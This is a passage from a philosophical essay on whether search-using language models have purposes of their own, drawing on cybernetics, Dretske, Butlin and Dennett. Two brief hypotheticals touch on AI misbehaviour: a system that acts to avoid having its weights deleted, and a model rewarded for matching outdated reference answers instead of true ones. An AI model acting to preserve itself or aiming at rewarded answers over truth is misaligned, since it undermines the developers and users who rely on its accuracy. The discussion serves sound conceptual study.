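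The same choice arises with the context. The model's policy never changes if a policy is a function from the whole context to the next query, but earlier results can change it if a policy is a function from only the latest result, because the same result may then lead to a different query. MacDermott and colleagues make a closely related criticism of *Discovering Agents*. They argue that it does not define what makes a variable a mechanism, and so can find an agent in one description of a system but not in an equivalent one.

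If we accepted only the description in which nothing changes, we would also have to deny that people adapt. We could treat the physical laws governing a person's nerve cells as her rule and everything she has learned as its input, and that rule never changes. Kenton and colleagues explain adaptation through repeated trials, in which the mouse learns from earlier attempts. Several searches in one session can serve as such trials, so I would count changes within the context as adaptation, provided that the claim is limited to the system that includes the context.

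A model that has worked out the new meaning of the minus sign keeps this adaptation only while the evidence remains in its context. In a new session it will make the same mistake again, unless the software has saved a note or further training has changed the weights. The modified thermostat's adaptation lasts longer because its switch stays where it is. An experimenter can test whether the model's adaptation persists by running the changed tool in two separate sessions and checking whether the model repeats the mistake at the start of the second.

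Adaptation to a changed effect is therefore the best of these tests for separating an ordinary thermostat from a searching model. The two differ in degree, because a thermostat with a reversing switch can pass for one particular change, while a model may be able to handle many. The table uses the same boundary around the model as before and treats the behaviour as starting when the question arrives. It leaves out the two scores, which do not give a simple verdict.

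| Test | Ordinary thermostat with furnace | Striking snake | Model without search | Searching model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Passes | Passes | Passes for different wordings of a question | Passes, including when the available pages differ |
| Directive correlation | Passes | Passes | Passes, with the question as the earlier condition | Passes |
| Nagel's independence condition | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
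| Bennett's condition | Fails | Fails if one reflex explains every strike | Depends on what counts as one generalisation | Depends on what counts as one generalisation |
| Ultrastability | Fails | Fails within one strike | Fails | Passes if repeated failure changes how it searches |
| Adapts when told that its actions have a new effect | Fails | Fails | Can pass | Can pass |
| Discovers the new effect and adapts | Fails | Fails within one strike | Fails | Can pass if the results reveal it |

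## Is the purpose the system's own, its maker's or the observer's?

Unlike an ordinary thermostat, a searching model can adapt when its tools change, but it may still be carrying out somebody else's purpose. When it looks for the documentary about Finnish rock groups, the user wants the title, the developers wanted a model that answers questions, and an observer can describe the queries as aimed at an answer. It doesn't follow that the model itself wants to find out anything.

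Philosophers have long sorted purposes by their source. Nahas explains that a knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from the knife's maker or user. Organisms appear to have intrinsic purposes because they grow, repair themselves and reproduce through their own activity. The 1943 paper called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", which groups it with organisms, although engineers built it to sink ships.

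### Desire and belief

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose. He accepted the point and, in a rejoinder, proposed that behaviour is purposive if the agent desires some future state of affairs, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves accordingly. This definition easily handles two cases that are difficult for the feedback criterion. The prospector's digging is purposive even though the hill is empty, because he wants gold and believes that digging will find it. The cat at the mousehole is waiting for a mouse if a mouse is what it wants.

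On this account, a torpedo has no purpose of its own unless it has desires and beliefs. But Taylor used both words broadly. He said that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it, and he said something similar about desire. If beliefs can be that tacit, a model that searches for "High Plains (United States)" may tacitly believe that the query will bring up the right page. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs of this kind to a thermostat.

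Taylor's account can still separate a thermostat from a searching model, because it requires a belief about means. A thermostat has a temperature reading and a setting, but nothing in it represents that the furnace warms the room, so nobody can correct it on that point. A model may change its query when someone tells it about the reversed minus sign. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the model reads about its tool while keeping the question the same.

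Desire is harder to test. If the experimenter changes the question and leaves the tool alone, the model will search for something else. This is weak evidence of desire, because a thermostat also heats to a different temperature when someone turns the dial. It also helps little if the model writes that it wants to find the film. The model learned to write from text in which people say what they want, so it could produce that sentence whether or not it has the desire.

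Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue for a minimal notion of agency that researchers can inspect. Their criteria include that beliefs and desires ground the system's actions, and that the actions follow coherently from its model of the world. Researchers could apply these criteria to a searching model by looking for an internal state that tracks whether the question is still open, altering that state, and seeing whether the model stops searching. Finding such a state would favour Taylor's verdict that the purpose is the model's own, because he did not require the agent to feel its desire. Anyone who does require feeling would need different evidence.

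Taylor's standard may also be too high for simple animals. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to explain simpler forms of agency. An amoeba following a source probably has no beliefs about means. If its behaviour is still its own in a way that a torpedo's is not, something other than such beliefs must explain the difference.

### The torpedo and its pilot

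Jonas thought that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one, and that the difference lay in need. His example was a torpedo steered by a human pilot, where the torpedo serves a purpose that the pilot has. If engineers replace the pilot with a microphone and a steering mechanism, the torpedo may follow exactly the same course, and an observer using the 1943 method would find no difference. But according to Jonas, no one aboard is trying to hit the ship any more.

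A cyberneticist could reply that the pilot may also be a feedback system. His eyes register the ship's bearing, his brain compares it with the torpedo's heading, and his hands correct the difference. It is unclear why he should have a purpose if a mechanism that does the same thing has none.

Jonas answered that feedback may explain how the pilot's perception guides his movements, but not why he cares about the result. In animals, he argued, concern connects perception with movement, and concern comes from need. An organism has to keep renewing itself from its surroundings to exist at all, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. A thermostat loses nothing if its furnace runs out of fuel.

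By this standard, a searching model serves purposes but has none of its own, because its weights stay on a disk when nobody is using it and a wrong answer does not endanger them.

Jonas's own example creates a difficulty. A pilot who rides a torpedo into a ship will die, so his purpose conflicts with his most basic need. Jonas could reply that only a creature with needs can have purposes, but that some of those purposes can work against its survival. This reply is coherent, but it means that nobody can tell whether a particular purpose is genuine by asking which need it meets.

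### A bacterium and a language model

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a related standard to language models in more detail. They set three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and in doing so set itself apart from its surroundings. Its norms, meaning what counts as good or bad for it, must arise from that activity. It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and regulate those interactions according to its norms.

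Their model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the chemistry that keeps it alive and the membrane that separates it from the water. Because the bacterium depends on this process to survive, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly.

A language model fails the first two conditions, because people and other machines keep it running and developers chose the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros say it partly meets the third. A bare model responds to a prompt, but a model that reads its own output and uses tools can partly escape this limit by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A searching model's context works like those notes.

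They conclude that language models are automata with no purposes of their own. The models' output is "purpose-structured", because they learn from texts in which people express purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps it within limits that people can interpret. A 2025 update also discusses models trained to reason at length and tool-using products such as ChatGPT Agent, and reaches the same conclusion.

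Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model never detects that it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This argument fits searching models poorly. When GPT-5-nano received irrelevant pages, it made its queries more specific without anyone pointing out that the pages were bad. They could reply that a bad page is itself a prompt, but then the sugar in the water is also a prompt for the bacterium. Their stronger argument is that nothing in the model depends on whether it succeeds.

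They can also explain more about the pilot than Jonas can, because they do not think norms have to come from metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that sustain themselves through use, and may act to preserve an identity as a philosopher or a soldier. This explains how a man can knowingly steer to his death. It also makes machines harder to rule out, since a self-sustaining network of habits does not obviously need a metabolism.

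The answer could therefore be different for a different kind of system. Suppose a searching system has to pay for its own computing time. Each question costs one credit, each correct answer earns two, and the software deletes the system's weights when the balance reaches zero. Searching would then help keep the system in existence. An engineer can confirm this by making its answers earn nothing and watching the balance fall.

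Barandiaran and Almendros might say that the danger is artificial, because the designers added the deletion rule to a system that could exist without it. Whether the system could exist without the rule is also a fact about how it works, so inspection can settle it. But if concern in Jonas's sense requires experience, no change to the system's search results could show whether it cared, because a system trained to protect its balance might do everything that a concerned system would do.

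### What the maker wanted

The purpose might come from outside the model, as it does for a knife. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) suggests that the instrumental purposes of devices belong in a different domain from the purposes that older philosophy found in nature. A thermostat keeps a room warm because somebody wanted a warm room and built the device for that.

Nahas argues that cybernetics could not explain purpose by comparing organisms with machines, because the purposes of machines depend on the goals of agents. A goal, he says, has to originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. Explaining an organism's purposes by treating it as a machine therefore gets the order of explanation backwards.

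If a searching model's purpose is its maker's, the model has too many purposes. The developers may want a product that people will pay for, while the user wants to know about a documentary. The model can also do something none of them wants, as with Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon that turns out to kill the innocent. One can learn what the maker intended by reading the design documents or asking, but one cannot predict from that what a badly built machine will do.

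### Behaviour that occurs because it works

The philosopher Larry Wright offered an account that does not need to mention a maker. Koons (1998) states it in two parts and traces it to Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behavior* (1964). (This is not the Richard Taylor who argued with Wiener.) Behaviour B occurs for the sake of goal G if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

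The second part excludes the marble in a bowl. Rolling downhill brings the marble to the bottom, but it rolls because of gravity and the slope, and would still roll if the slope led off a table. A snake's strike satisfies the second part because snakes whose strikes caught frogs left more offspring. These causes all lie in the past, so no future event has to cause an earlier one.

A thermostat also passes this test. It switches on the furnace because doing so warms the room, and a designer wired it that way for that reason. A searching model trained on right answers searches as it does because training favoured the ways of searching that led to those answers.

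The formula also covers some odd cases. In an example the philosopher Christopher Boorse used against Wright, a hose springs a leak and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak continues because it releases gas, but nobody would say that it continues for the sake of releasing gas. How the effect helps cause the behaviour seems to matter. In the snake's case, many strikes occurred, some succeeded, and the successes shaped later strikes, whereas the hose leaked only once.

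Even with a proper history, the formula may leave the goal unclear. Suppose the reference answers to 95 of 100 training questions are true and the other five are out of date. A model that always gives the true answer earns 95 rewards, and one that always matches the reference earns 100. The two aims are rewarded equally on most questions, but on the other five only matching the reference is rewarded, which is not the aim the developers intended. If the history determines the model's purpose, that purpose may be closer to matching a reference than to telling the truth.

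### Wired or learned

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to know when behaviour is the system's own and when it merely reflects its designer's plan. He distinguished why a thermostat turned the furnace on just now from why it is able to turn the furnace on at all. The furnace came on because the room got cold and a metal strip bent, but the bending strip can switch it on only because someone wired it to do so. The thermostat's internal state carries information about the temperature, but that state controls the furnace because of the designer's knowledge, not the thermostat's.

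Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's alternative as three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with some feature of its surroundings. The system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state. It must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at various things and finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers red. This internal state now causes pecking because it indicated pellets, and no designer made the connection.

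Dretske's learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it is not clear why the connection has to come from learning instead of evolution or design. His objection is sharper if we imagine two thermostats with identical circuits, one wired by an engineer and the other left to try its switch both ways for a week and keep the arrangement that warmed the room. They will behave identically from now on, yet by Dretske's requirement only the second would count as acting.

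As a partial defence, Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. The engineer already knew which way to connect the switch, but the second thermostat had to learn this. Much of what a searching model does is closer to the second thermostat's behaviour, since its developers did not have to know which queries would work.

Butlin notes with some surprise that Dretske, writing in 1993, held genuine artificial intelligence to be impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Search-R1 appears to be both. People chose its training questions, reward and algorithm, but they did not write the rule that leads from a failed search to a new query.

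### Does training on right answers count?

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to output "panda" when its internal activity had a pattern that correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions but pursues no goal. Its feedback gave the correct label for each picture, and its output had no effect on the next picture.

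In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number that indicates how well things are going, and each output affects what the system encounters next. The system can therefore learn to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes such systems agents.

His example is Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After an action, the system changes its estimate in proportion to this quantity:

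reward received + γ × estimated value of the best next action − previous estimate for the action just taken

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the question about the Colorado orogeny, the first query earns no reward itself but reveals the name "High Plains". If the system's estimate for that query was 0.2 and its estimate for the best next query is now 0.7, then with γ = 1 the result is 0 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the system raises its estimate for the first query. Over many attempts, credit for the right answer passes back to the steps that led to it.

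Search-R1 uses different algorithms, but its training also makes queries more likely when they later lead to a right answer. It therefore counts as a learner on Butlin's criterion. Other searching models have different training histories, so the criterion does not classify them all the same way.

| How the model came to search | What the feedback specified | Did its own queries affect its later inputs during this training? | Did later success shape its queries? |
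|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the context | Nothing, because the weights did not change | No such training | No |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | The correct next token | No | Only the demonstrators' success |
| Imitation of another model's successful traces | The correct next token | No | Only through the choice of traces |
| Reinforcement learning with a search engine | Whether the final answer was right | Yes | Yes |

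The third row, which describes Yao and colleagues' smaller models, is the hardest to judge. These models learned by copying traces, as AlexNet learned by matching labels. But they copied those particular traces because the traces had succeeded, which satisfies Wright's formula, though perhaps not Butlin's.

The criterion doesn't depend on searching either. The model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine could still learn to write an intermediate step because that step made a correct answer more likely. If the model's own text counts as part of its environment, its behaviour is instrumental too.

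In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin distinguishes this minimal agency from a richer form. He thinks a system may be acting for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to work out in advance where different actions would lead. Researchers call this forward search, a term unrelated to search engines. A searching model might do something like it by considering what two queries would return before choosing one. Its written plan would be evidence of this only if changing the predicted results also changed its choice.

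Training a system with rewards does not settle whether reward is its goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe as a dogma the field's common assumption that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a reward signal. The bird in Butlin's example learned to peck at pellets because they tasted good, but its pecking is aimed at the pellets rather than the taste. Search-R1 still searches when someone uses the finished model, although it no longer receives rewards.

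For Dretske and Butlin, whether the model has a goal of its own depends on its past. If the training records showed that rewards had been unrelated to right answers, finding right answers would not count as the model's goal, however well it searched. Its queries alone could not reveal this, because two models with identical weights behave alike whatever their histories. The records may be enough to decide the question, or an experimenter can repeat the training with two copies, rewarding one for right answers and the other at random. If only the first learns to reword failed queries, rewarding right answers shaped that behaviour.

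Butlin holds that the finished system has goals because of the training it went through. This is hard to reconcile with the rewiring test of Kenton and colleagues, under which the training process usually counts as an agent and the finished policy does not. They disagree about whether a purpose must be open to revision or need only have been acquired in the right way.

### "May be interpreted"

Under the 1943 definition, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which seems to let the observer decide. Dennett developed the most influential view of this kind. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up, and the design stance uses what it is built to do. With the intentional stance, one treats it as an agent and works out what it would be sensible for it to do,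 given its beliefs and desires.

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, although little is gained by it. He pointed out that the device has a very thin connection with the world. If it were attached to different parts, it could regulate the water in a tank, so nothing inside it makes its "belief" about temperature rather than water. He then imagined giving it additions such as more ways of sensing the room and a way to order fuel. With each addition, its internal states would fit fewer situations, and it would become more natural to say that it had beliefs about a particular house. He saw no point in this process at which real belief suddenly began.

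A searching model is much further along this scale than a thermostat. The same weights can answer any question, but once the context contains two film titles, a failed search and a list of suggestions, the model's next query would suit few tasks.

An observer-based account risks letting anyone find a purpose anywhere. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can describe it as having exactly that goal, and can even describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. The problem also has a mathematical form, because if every outcome has a value of 0, all actions are equally good and any possible behaviour maximises value. Behaviour alone therefore never fixes a single goal, so the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

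*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes that whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary", and compares that choice to picking a frame of reference. A passenger on a train moves at 0 kilometres an hour relative to the seat and 100 relative to the track, and both figures are objectively correct. But physics also has a rule for converting one figure into the other. The paper does not yet have such a rule for goals, and it leaves a precise definition of frames to later work.

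### Interpretations that predict

Dennett's principle is to choose a description by its usefulness, which the paper mentions as one option. This makes purpose much less arbitrary, because the observer who chooses a description has no control over whether its predictions come true.

In the imaginary test, the model answered at once in 18 of the 20 runs with a useful page and in 5 of the 20 runs with a page about cheese. One observer says that the model is trying to give a supported answer. She predicts that it will answer when the page helps and search again when it does not, and she is right in 33 of the 40 runs. Another observer says that the model is trying to finish quickly. He predicts that it will answer at once every time, and he is right in 23 runs. Both were free to interpret the model as they chose, but her interpretation is better because it predicts the model's behavior more accurately.

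Prediction can also help observers decide between goals that the training history leaves open, as in the test with two figures for the number of rooms in a hotel. They do not need to know how the developers trained the model.

A serious objection to resting purpose on prediction is that someone with the weights and a fast enough computer could calculate the probability of every query without mentioning a goal. If the goal is only a convenience for people who cannot do this calculation, the model would seem to lose its purpose once somebody could. Dennett's answer is that the pattern the goal describes exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. The person with the computer could predict each query separately and still miss that different words in different situations all help to settle the same question.

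That answer works only if there is such a pattern, which experiments can test. Suppose someone found that a model always builds its next query from the last capitalised phrase in its results. This would often look like pursuit of an answer, since useful names tend to be capitalised. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could put an irrelevant name at the end of a page that also contains the right one. If the model searched for the irrelevant name every time, the rule would predict its queries better than the goal did, and there would be no reason to say that it was looking for the answer.
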